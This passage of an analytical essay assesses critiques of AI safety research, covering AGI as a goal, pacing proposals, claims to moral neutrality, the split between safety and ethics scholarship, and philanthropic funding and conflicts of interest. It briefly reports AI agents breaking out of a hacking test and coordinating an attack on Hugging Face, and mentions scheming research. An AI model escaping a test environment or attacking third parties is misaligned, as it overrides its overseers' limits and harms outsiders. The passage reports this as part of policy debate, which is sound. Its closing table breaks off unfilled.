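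Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, are a weaker substitute. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in real use, partly because test material leaks into training data.

The Hugging Face incident shows a problem that Gebru and Torres's argument does not cover. The models had a well-defined task, a test of hacking skills, and broke out anyway. An agent that can change its own operating conditions is hard to certify even for a narrow task. Builders who want testable systems would therefore have to limit what those systems can do on their own as well as what they are used for.

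A defender of general systems could reply that people are general too. Authorities license a doctor to practice medicine, supervise her and hold her responsible for her mistakes, without testing her on everything she might do. Similarly, a company could build one general model, and a hospital could test it for reading scans. This is a good answer for errors in ordinary use, but it doesn't help with people who misuse the model or with harm that happens before any customer has it, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

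Some people in AI safety accept much of the engineering argument. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio wrote in *Science* that governance should address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the law treat building AGI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The engineering argument applies most strongly to companies that advertise safe AGI.

### A field without AGI as its goal

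Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues want the whole field to stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The one closest to the engineering argument is "generality debt", in which builders rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, which makes the postponed work harder later.

Another trap is the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the term "AGI" as though they agreed on its meaning. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet the charter's definition and still lose money, or it could earn the profits by doing only a few things very well.

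Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. Margaret Mitchell, one of the group, told Hendrix that she had worked at an assistive technology company where the goal was to help people and AGI was irrelevant.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better definitions of AGI might avoid some of the traps, and Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that the scientific failings they describe exist independently of AGI. If the field must have a single goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is even vaguer than AGI, and companies building AGI already claim to pursue it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that researchers have established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. But those methods work for a particular tool and group of users, so most of the benefit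 would come from specific goals rather than this general one.

Their proposal would also leave safety researchers with a problem, because if universities gave up AGI and the leading companies did not, somebody would still have to study the companies' systems.

### Whether AGI is inevitable

AI Now argues that talk of AGI gives the technology a "veneer of inevitability". If people assume that another company will build AGI whenever one declines to, governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists. In a 2023 essay, *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Morozov called this outlook "A.G.I.-ism". He thinks its believers stop looking for better ways to improve human life because they regard AGI as inevitable, and as beneficial once it has been made safe. He also expects AGI companies to follow Uber by subsidising their services until users and public agencies depend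 on them, then raising prices. Morozov adds that this could happen even if AGI did not exist, citing the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos.

Anyone who calls AGI inevitable is predicting that no government or group of governments will stop the few companies able to build it. Such predictions can mislead the people who act on them. AI Now notes that the Reagan administration spent $1 billion in the 1980s on a programme to advance AI, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed to meet its own goals. Its failure is a reason to be wary of policies based on fear of a rival, but it is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive, because today's systems are vastly more capable than those of the 1980s.

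Expecting AGI is also different from thinking that nobody can prevent it. People buy flood insurance without believing that flood defences are useless. The mistake critics describe is letting a forecast replace a decision, and governance research can encourage it. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, covers the policies and organisational structures that AGI companies could use to reduce risk. It takes their aim of building AGI as given and expresses the hope that they will adopt good practices voluntarily. An expert can answer such a survey without approving of the aim. But if most of a field's advice takes this form, lawmakers may conclude that the decision to build AGI is no longer theirs.

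### Halts and pacing

The simplest reply to the charge of technosolutionism is that many people in AI safety want political action. MIRI and Krueger want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. A halt is not a technical fix, and wanting one does not suggest that they think AGI is unstoppable.

Gebru distrusts some of these appeals. In a 2023 discussion with Torres, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she says that Musk warns of an apocalypse whenever a leading AI company is outside his control, and then starts his own. She would rather have governments deal with the exploitation of data workers, the spread of machine-written text, and false accusations based on face recognition. Her explanation fits Musk but not campaigners who have no company to protect.

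The charge also fits poorly with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Most signatories had little control over their employers, and slower development could cost them money.

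Amodei gave more detail in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law that would require leading companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the same accusation Gebru makes against AI companies from the left.

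These proposals are hard to describe as technosolutionism because they rely on laws, inspectors and international agreements. People who ask governments to set the pace of AI clearly think it can be controlled.

Critics can answer that the 90-day waiting period limits how soon AI may help to build stronger AI but still assumes that it will. Evaluators could run many tests in 90 days, but hardly any country could hold a serious public debate in that time about whether the next model should be built. If Gebru and Torres are right about unscoped systems, even the extra tests could not show that the next model was safe.

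The power to block training is the best answer to this objection, because a government could use it to stop a dangerous model for as long as the danger lasted. But it covers only dangerous models, and citizens might reject a safe AGI because they did not want it to replace their work or enrich its owners. None of the measures Amodei lists would let them block one for those reasons.

Opponents of AGI still have a practical reason to support pacing, since a halt would need much the same inspectors and international checks. But they also have reason to be cautious, because regulators who depend on the companies for expertise may find it hard to refuse them. A law could meet part of the objection by requiring the legislature to vote on whether companies may take each large step in capability at all.

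## The claim to ethical neutrality

Critics say AI safety research is full of moral choices that researchers overlook or leave unstated, although it looks more like engineering than like an openly political choice, such as having legislators vote on each large step in AI. How far the critics are right depends on what kind of neutrality the researchers claim.

### Three kinds of neutrality

Someone who presents AI safety as neutral could mean any of three things:

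- Neutral method: researchers measure what a model does, whatever anyone thinks it ought to do. According to *Mind the Gap!*, the field often treats alignment as "a formal property to be verified".
- Neutral aim: researchers make AI do what its designers or users intend, whatever that is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe one group of risks that the field studies as "AI systems pursuing goals other than what their designers have intended".
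- Neutral benefit: the work serves everyone. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, quotes OpenAI's aim of building AGI that "benefits all humanity".

The first two are scholars' descriptions of the field, and the third is a company's own promise. None contains the word "neutral", and longtermist philosophers argue openly for their moral views. But researchers can also imply neutrality by staying silent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe people who refuse to discuss the tensions between AI safety and AI ethics "under the banner of neutrality", and who answer hard questions by telling everyone to focus on the technical work.

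Neutral method is the easiest of the three to defend. Two people with opposite politics who count how often a model lies to its testers should get the same number. Their values affect what they decide to count and what they do about the result. Suppose one setting of a filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with bioweapons but also 5 per cent of innocent biology questions, while another blocks 90 per cent of the bioweapons requests and 0.5 per cent of the innocent questions. Researchers can measure all four rates without settling which setting is better.

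The claim that the aim itself is neutral is harder to defend, because a definition that mentions only designers leaves out everyone else. If a landlord wants an AI system to turn away tenants from one ethnic group, and it does so reliably, it is aligned with him. Few safety researchers would be content with that. Companies already train their models to refuse some requests, which overrides some users' intentions. Most people welcome this when the request is for a bioweapon, but it is still a moral choice. Sticking to the narrow aim is not neutral either, because it leaves such choices to whoever owns the system.

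"All humanity" could mean every person or people in aggregate. Hardly any technology benefits every person. If AI greatly raised total income while a tenth of workers lost their livelihoods, it would benefit humanity only in the second sense. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, asks "safety for whom?" and compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counts discrimination among the harms that a safe system avoids. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, focused on mass casualties and severe financial damage, so a model could meet either standard while failing the other. Wang also quotes Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who asked "is that not existential for her?" at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, referring to a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images.

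If the danger is extinction, the answer to Wang's question is everyone, but the answer is less simple for measures meant to prevent extinction. Wang notes that US export controls on advanced chips, which are mostly about competition with China, are also treated as safety policy. People in China and the United States will not share the burden of that policy equally.

### Crary's objection to the impartial standpoint

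Anyone who treats humanity's benefit as a sum needs a way of adding it up. Crary thinks that the usual way is itself a moral stance, and a bad one. Her argument, from *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) and the 2026 talk, runs roughly as follows:

1. Longtermists and effective altruists compare outcomes by how much wellbeing they contain.
2. To compare wellbeing across continents, species and centuries, they assume that an observer can recognise it from no particular standpoint, or from what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "point of view of the universe".
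3. Some injustices are visible only to people who know the history of the social arrangements that cause them and how those arrangements work.
4. An observer who sets history and social position aside will miss these injustices.
5. The choice of method therefore settles a moral question, which is what counts as a harm, before anyone has added anything up.

Crary means the wrongs that anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements protest, including obstacles that keep a group from flourishing and the failure to pay reparations. She adds that unjust arrangements often last because they conceal the suffering they cause. An observer who relies on standard statistics may therefore find little wrong.

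Consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, can reply that an injustice counts if it makes people's lives worse, and that researchers who left it out of their calculations should include it. Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer argued in 2018 that effective altruists can in principle evaluate a social movement just as they evaluate a malaria charity. Effective altruists can also use the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory.

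Crary answers that this "falls flat" because effective altruists would still depend on the detached standpoint to reach a single judgment about what does the most good. But a consequentialist could learn about an injustice from the people who suffer it, study its history, and then give their wellbeing the same weight as anyone else's. The fourth premise is therefore true of careless observers, but not of everyone who adds up wellbeing.

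Crary's criticism of what the sum measures is stronger. Two towns might have equally ill populations, one because of a drought and the other because officials diverted its water to a richer district. If the same money would cure as many people in either town, someone who compares only wellbeing has no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who believes in reparations will say that the second town has a claim that the first lacks. A consequentialist can reply that compensating the second town would deter other officials, but that makes the claim depend on its usefulness. This is a moral disagreement that no further information about the towns would settle. Crary is therefore right that the method is not neutral, though this does not show that it is wrong. Counting everyone equally is also a moral stance, and people have often used it against racism and favouritism.

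Crary's objection applies to much more than longtermism. She thinks Singer's version of effective altruism has the same defect, even though he doubts that the present is a uniquely important moment in history and would rather fight poverty. She also rejects the whole debate in population ethics over whether adding happy people makes the world better, and wants philosophers to "dissolve not solve" its puzzles. If she is right, the calculation that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save 82 million living people is also suspect, because it adds up lives from no particular standpoint. The arithmetic a health minister uses to choose between two vaccines would be suspect for the same reason. Knowing the history of a country's injustices would help the minister see who has gone without care, but they would still have to compare numbers of deaths.

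In her 2026 talk, Crary argues that AI leaders borrow longtermists' reasoning to excuse the harm their products do now. This is a fair objection to an executive who sets future digital happiness against present exploitation, but it applies less to safety research. She describes that research as concerned only with a theoretical rogue AGI, whereas Silva and Oduro found very few conference papers mainly about loss of control. She also saw no clear reason to expect language models to become "agentic", meaning able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Three months later, OpenAI's agents spent days coordinating their attack on Hugging Face. Whether or not they reflected in her sense, they were agentic enough to be dangerous. This weakens her judgment that the danger is only theoretical, though not her moral argument, which does not depend on whether models become agentic.

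### Who defines the risk

Cremer and Kemp make a more political objection in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that a narrow group has defined the worst catastrophes on everybody's behalf:

1. Nobody can define the loss of humanity's potential without some view of what a good future would be.
2. The most widely used definition takes that view from transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, a combination that few people accept.
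3. Researchers who use the definition are gaining influence over governments.
4. While people disagree about morality, it is undemocratic and dangerous to give one small group so much say over the fate of the species.
5. The field should therefore state its moral assumptions and let many more people judge which risks are worth taking.

For the second premise, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and only some of these are total utilitarians. They also expect most people to find it strange that Bostrom's definition puts a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as a nuclear war that soon kills everyone. Bostrom could answer that disasters in the same category need not be equally bad, since a village flood and a tsunami are both natural disasters. But he made this the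 category that people should worry about most, so it matters what he included in it.

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may still be correct, and that few surveys have asked the public about such questions. They also say that philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory, so a definition based on one of utilitarianism's rivals would be unrepresentative too. This strengthens their case for separating the study of how humanity might die out from the question of what its future should contain. For example, a biologist can estimate whether an engineered virus could kill everyone without deciding what kind of future humanity should have.

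One objection to the third premise is that these are scholars, not decision-makers. In the 2024 version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp answer that existential risk had appeared in a report by the UN secretary-general, that Boris Johnson had cited Ord while prime minister, and that a think tank was passing advice from the field's leading scholars to the British government. This is good evidence that the scholars had access, but weaker evidence that they changed any decision. Cremer and Kemp also found that Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations by May 2021, while one of the few papers proposing a different approach had 24. That paper came out only in 2018, which explains part of the difference.

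Cremer and Kemp's remedy is in some tension with Crary's argument. A majority can overlook an injustice to a minority as easily as a philosopher can, so a representative panel might define risk in a way that is popular but unjust. Cremer and Kemp want public deliberation as well as surveys, and deliberation would help if the people who bear the harm took part and the others listened.

### How the field forms its beliefs

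A moral view can also reach a research field through the way its members learn, publish and win money. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which First Monday published in 2024. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work, lists the four practices they examined:

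- Online forums and career advice, which bring people into the field.
- Forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities.
- Research on AI safety.
- Prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that this culture "fuses" moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Each practice could plausibly do this. A career adviser who ranks problems by importance has to decide what is important. A forecast that AGI is two years away makes slow research look pointless. Forum readers decide which papers get attention, and prize judges decide what counts as a good answer.

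Transformer reports that many researchers post their findings first on LessWrong or another website, without formal peer review. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, an author has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, they usually said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

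Researchers who already expect AI to turn against people may see signs of it too readily. One team, quoted in Transformer, compares research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. The team takes scheming seriously and wants stricter evidence for it. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given more than $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024. Transformer's decision to publish the article suggests that at least one part of this network tolerates criticism, though Cremer's account of the quarrel over her paper suggests that other parts did not.

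Shared values and informal publishing do not show that the field's beliefs are false. Medical researchers share the conviction that disease is bad, and computer scientists of every kind now post papers before review. Peer review in machine learning is also weak, since overworked reviewers increasingly delegate it to chatbots. Bias can also run in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. To show that the field's culture has misled its members, a critic would have to find results that they accept but outsiders cannot reproduce.

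### The spread into universities and governments

Defenders of the field can point out that it is no longer a small circle. Krueger said that until quite recently most academics thought of alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center spun off the evaluation group METR, later led safety work at a US government centre for AI standards. People can enter the field through a computer science degree or a government job without having read any longtermist philosophy.

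Ahmed and colleagues had already interpreted this spread differently. They think members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations ensure the community keeps its influence over debates about AI. Christiano's career fits their account, since he took the field's ideas into government. MATS is an ambiguous case, because donors close to effective altruism pay for much of the field's training.

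The field's subjects and methods should change as it grows if the newcomers bring their own views, but stay much the same if they only carry the old community's views further. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found some evidence of change when they compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, using software that scores how similar two abstracts are in meaning. The two fields grew more alike over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of this convergence may come from researchers in both fields using the same AI tools to write.

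### The split between safety and ethics

People who work in AI ethics are well placed to notice a safety paper's moral assumptions, but they seldom co-write one. For *Mind the Gap!*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers published by 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 45 per cent matched only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and the rest both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

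| Measure | Result | Result with field labels shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within one field | 83.1% | About 51% (estimate) |
| Safety and ethics authors linked by five or fewer steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest links between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest links that run through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

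A step links two people who have written a paper together. The estimate of 51 per cent comes from the separate figures for each field. Safety authors had 73.5 per cent of their collaborations with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2 per cent of theirs with other ethics authors. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety authors, 36 between ethics authors and 17 between the two fields. If the same people had chosen partners regardless of field, about 49 would have been between the two fields.

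The gap is large, but the method produces some of it. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the papers they write, so writing a paper together automatically makes two people's labels more alike. Just over half of the authors on the map had used terms from both fields, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one side.

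Another prominent claim in the paper's abstract is that 5 per cent of papers provide more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields. The results concern authors rather than papers, and the figure is almost as high when the labels are random. In most scientific networks, a few prolific people provide most of the connections, so the figure is very little evidence about safety and ethics in particular. The difference between 16.9 and 21.5 per cent is better evidence, and shows that the two groups are somewhat harder to connect than chance would predict. Co-authorship data also leave out people who read and cite the other field without joining it.

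### AI ethics has values too

Defenders of AI safety can reply that AI ethics is no more neutral than their own field. *The Stories We Govern By* describes how DAIR, Gebru's institute, treats technology as "contextual, situated, and political". Many ethics researchers start from critical theory and aim at justice, which is also a moral commitment.

Values also enter the field's mathematics. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 from the first group and 40 from the second would repay it. A perfect predictor would approve exactly those people, and so would approve the groups at different rates. To approve 50 from each, the bank would have to refuse at least ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to at least ten in the second who would not. Fairness can be defined mathematically as equal approval rates or as accurate prediction, but the formulas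 don't determine which to choose. Someone who thinks past discrimination caused the difference in repayment may prefer equal rates, while someone who cares most about judging individuals accurately may not.

The comparison shows that critics cannot dismiss safety research merely because values shape it, since they would have to dismiss their own work for the same reason. But it does not excuse safety researchers who claim neutrality, because scholars who call technology political do not claim to be neutral themselves. Roytburg and Miller report a different objection to ethics research from engineers, who say that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague to build into a model.

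### Problems that both fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways of dealing with the divide. People can try to discredit the other side, refuse to engage with it, share conferences while talking past each other, or work together without hiding their disagreements. They favour the last and suggest starting with "bridging problems", which both fields already study.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both want to explain how AI systems reach decisions, although ethics researchers mostly want people to be able to challenge bad decisions, while safety researchers want to prevent failures. Both worry about misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, and both try to teach AI systems human values. Their methods differ more. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers rarely do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written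 reasoning for signs of trouble, which the ethics papers did not attempt.

Roytburg and Miller propose three practical steps. Conferences could hold sessions for papers that technical and social scientists write together, and have mixed panels review them. Researchers could exchange methods, so that bias auditors use safety researchers' tools for looking inside models, and safety researchers ask the public which values an AI system should follow. The two fields could also share benchmarks, for example by requiring a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

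These steps would help most where the fields want the same thing for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave aside the influence of funders and the deeper disagreements, including those over longtermism and transhumanism. One of them sorted all 3,550 papers by title and abstract alone, so some of the apparent common ground may be only shared vocabulary. They accept that confrontation is sometimes better than a compromise that weakens regulation.

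A shared benchmark would at least make the moral choice public. Suppose one model resists 95 per cent of attacks but makes ten more errors per hundred cases for one ethnic group than for another, while a second model resists 85 per cent of attacks and makes two more errors per hundred for that group. Ranking them requires deciding how much unfairness to accept for better security, and the benchmark's designers would have to publish that decision as a number and defend it.

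## The claim to charity

Donors paid for much of AI safety's early growth, and they regard their grants as charity. Critics think that description flatters the donors. Part of the disagreement is about what the word means. People who call a gift charitable may mean that the donor intended to help others, that others benefited, or that the money relieved need. An oil company that buys malaria nets to improve its image relieves need with little intention of helping others. Someone who pays for a public observatory may want to benefit others, and succeed, without relieving anyone's need.

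An AI safety grant usually goes to researchers, who are seldom poor. The donor has to claim that the grant benefits everyone by making a disaster less likely, which is much harder to check than whether a bed net prevents malaria.

### From global health to AI safety

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, grew out of a search for cheap ways to save lives. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, in 2007. Moskovitz and Tuna set up a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. The two organisations formed a partnership that became Open Philanthropy, which began to fund AI safety in 2015. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving as it sought to work with more donors.

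In announcing the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) argued that safety is a natural cause for philanthropists:

1. Companies that advance AI usually reap the rewards quickly.
2. The risks are uncertain and distant, and fall mostly on other people.
3. Companies therefore spend too little on safety.
4. Donors can fill the gap, as they do for treatable diseases that companies have no incentive to fight because the patients are poor.

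This argument explains well why safety research might lack money, and it does not depend on posthumans or the far future. But it does not show that donors should fund the research, since a government could make AI companies pay for independent safety research, much as drug companies pay for clinical trials.

### How much money there is

Critics often cite a figure for Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending that is now far too low. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), puts the foundation's spending on alignment research at $336 million. The number comes from a 2023 LessWrong post, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, where it covered all the foundation's AI safety grants up to that time, about 12 per cent of everything it had given.

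Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety and security of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the main private funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
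| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |

Adding the smaller funders to the list raises the total from about $550 million to almost $1.8 billion and lowers Coefficient Giving's share from nearly three-quarters to a little over half. Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

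Single gifts can also be very large. Crary notes that Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute $650 million in 2021, and that Musk gave it $14 million. Buterin's gift was in cryptocurrency, and one estimate on the LessWrong page was based on the assumption that the institute could turn only about half of it into cash.

Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had promised grants to many effective altruist charities when FTX collapsed in fraud. Some of them had planned around the money, and some had to return what they had already received. Stolen money can still help people in need, but the donor is being generous with what belongs to someone else.

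Governments, companies and investors now pay for some safety research too, which makes it less dependent on charity. Loi and colleagues note that Britain's Alignment Project draws on governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropy. The bulletin covers mainly private donors, so its totals cannot show how fast the public share is growing.

### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 could multiply the money available. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

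The company has made promises of its own. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives TechCrunch's estimate of what three sources could provide:

- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5 per cent of the company's shares: about $80 billion.
- Employees' pledges of shares to charities they choose: about $23 billion.
- Anthropic's matching gifts, which are worth up to three times what an employee gives: about $53 billion.

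These sums may shrink. TechCrunch valued the fund's 850 million shares at about $95 each, but they went on sale at $83, which would make the fund worth $10 billion less. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the price fell below $83 within a week and that the founders can revoke their pledges. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some donated shares will go into accounts from which donors recommend grants later, so charities may wait years for the money.

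TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money Anthropic employees plan to give away will go to effective altruist and AI safety organisations. The company's staff already have close ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four leading rivals combined. But animal charities and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, are also preparing for donations. Peter Singer called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty.

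### Philanthropy as reputation laundering

Crary thinks that such giving improves the reputation of an industry that does harm. In her talk of April 2026 she argued roughly as follows:

1. Effective altruists treat giving as a form of investment and look for the largest measurable return.
2. Donors who give this way take the economic system for granted, and do not ask how they came to be so rich or what harm that did.
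3. Longtermists then rank safe AGI as humanity's most important philanthropic project.
4. Companies that build AGI can therefore present their business as a gift to humanity, and the harm it does now as a minor cost.
5. Researchers at institutes that technology billionaires fund make this respectable.

Her best evidence for the fourth step is Musk's remark about his own companies, "They are philanthropy." Someone who accepts that description could count every dollar spent on data centres as a donation.

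Anthropic's giving fits her argument in a subtler way. Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, told Fortune (2026) that philanthropy is part of how the founders think the company should be run. One Anthropic programme pays people to work at nonprofits and gives at least 400 of these organisations $10,000 each and free use of its model Claude. The nonprofits benefit, and Anthropic gains users who may later pay. The Public Benefit Fund may also receive another 2 per cent of the company's shares each time Anthropic's valuation rises by more than half of its value at listing, starting at a share price of about $124.50. The company can then truthfully say that its commercial success funds charitable work, which makes it awkward for anyone who runs that work to want the company to slow down.

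Crary's example of the Future of Life Institute fits less well. The institute, which Musk and Buterin's money supports, campaigns to slow AI development, so funding it would be a poor way for Musk to make AGI look like charity.

Safety grants are also too small to sustain the race today. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion from its listing, about 45 times what all the private funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. Philanthropy mattered more at the start. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and accepted donations, including one from Moskovitz, who fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business. He meant his gift as charity, but it helped to found a company that he now thinks is moving too fast.

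Crary's remedy is to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education. That would end effective altruists' grants to universities, but research on present harms would also lose funding unless governments replaced the grants it gets from other foundations.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Several donors who fund AI safety also invested in the companies it is supposed to restrain. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, when the company was worth $623 million, according to the Estonian newspaper Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were early investors too. A donor in this position has a reason to prefer grants that make a company look safer over grants that might slow it down, and groups that depend on the donor have a reason to take that preference into account.

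Moskovitz and Tuna have dealt with the personal side of this conflict. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

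Giving the shares away does not remove the conflict until the nonprofit sells them. Forbes estimated that the couple had donated at most 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth $12 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a new law cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the nonprofit would lose $1.2 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. A successful campaign for that law would therefore leave the nonprofit with less money for later campaigns.

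The Substack writer Kevin Bass has made the more serious charge that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, help to fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays this allegation without having checked it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation. METR takes no money from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. To show that the money has affected METR's work, Bass would need evidence that METR judges Anthropic more gently than evaluators with other funders do.

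Employees' donations may create a similar problem. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, led the February 2026 revision of its safety policy. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has observed that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from employees who do.

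Some campaigners think the conflict already determines who gets money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder can have other reasons to turn down an applicant, so one refusal is weak evidence for her claim.

Tallinn's stated priorities are evidence against the charge. According to the bulletin, they include speed limits on AI, liability laws, certification of data centres, veto committees and off-switches. Several of these could lower the value of his investments. But donors may not act on the priorities they state, so a funder could answer Elmore more convincingly by publishing the applications it refused and how far each applicant wanted to restrict AI companies.

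Donors outside effective altruism have the same conflict. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network announced that their organizations had bought Anthropic shares alongside the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Ford also supports the Algorithmic Justice League, which persuaded the US tax authority to stop requiring face recognition for online accounts. If owning Anthropic shares casts doubt on a donor's grants for AI safety, it should cast the same doubt on Ford's grants for AI ethics.

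### What a donor could do with a million dollars

Even a donor who has done nothing wrong has to answer the objection that the money should go to people who need help now. One test of this objection is how much an AI safety grant would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save as many living people as the same amount spent on malaria nets.

At the $4,000 per life that Greaves and MacAskill used, $1 million spent on nets saves 250 people. If AI would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, a safety grant matches this when it lowers the probability of extinction by

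250 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00000003,

or about one in 33 million. At $8,000 per life, the nets would save 125 people, and the grant would have to lower the risk by only one in 66 million.

Nobody can measure whether a grant has achieved one of these reductions, though they are so small that safety may seem clearly the better choice. The donor has to estimate how likely extinction is and what share of that risk the money removes. The table gives the expected number of living people that $1 million would save if it had a thousandth of the effect of $1 billion.

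| Chance that AI kills everyone | $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | It removes 0.1% | It removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
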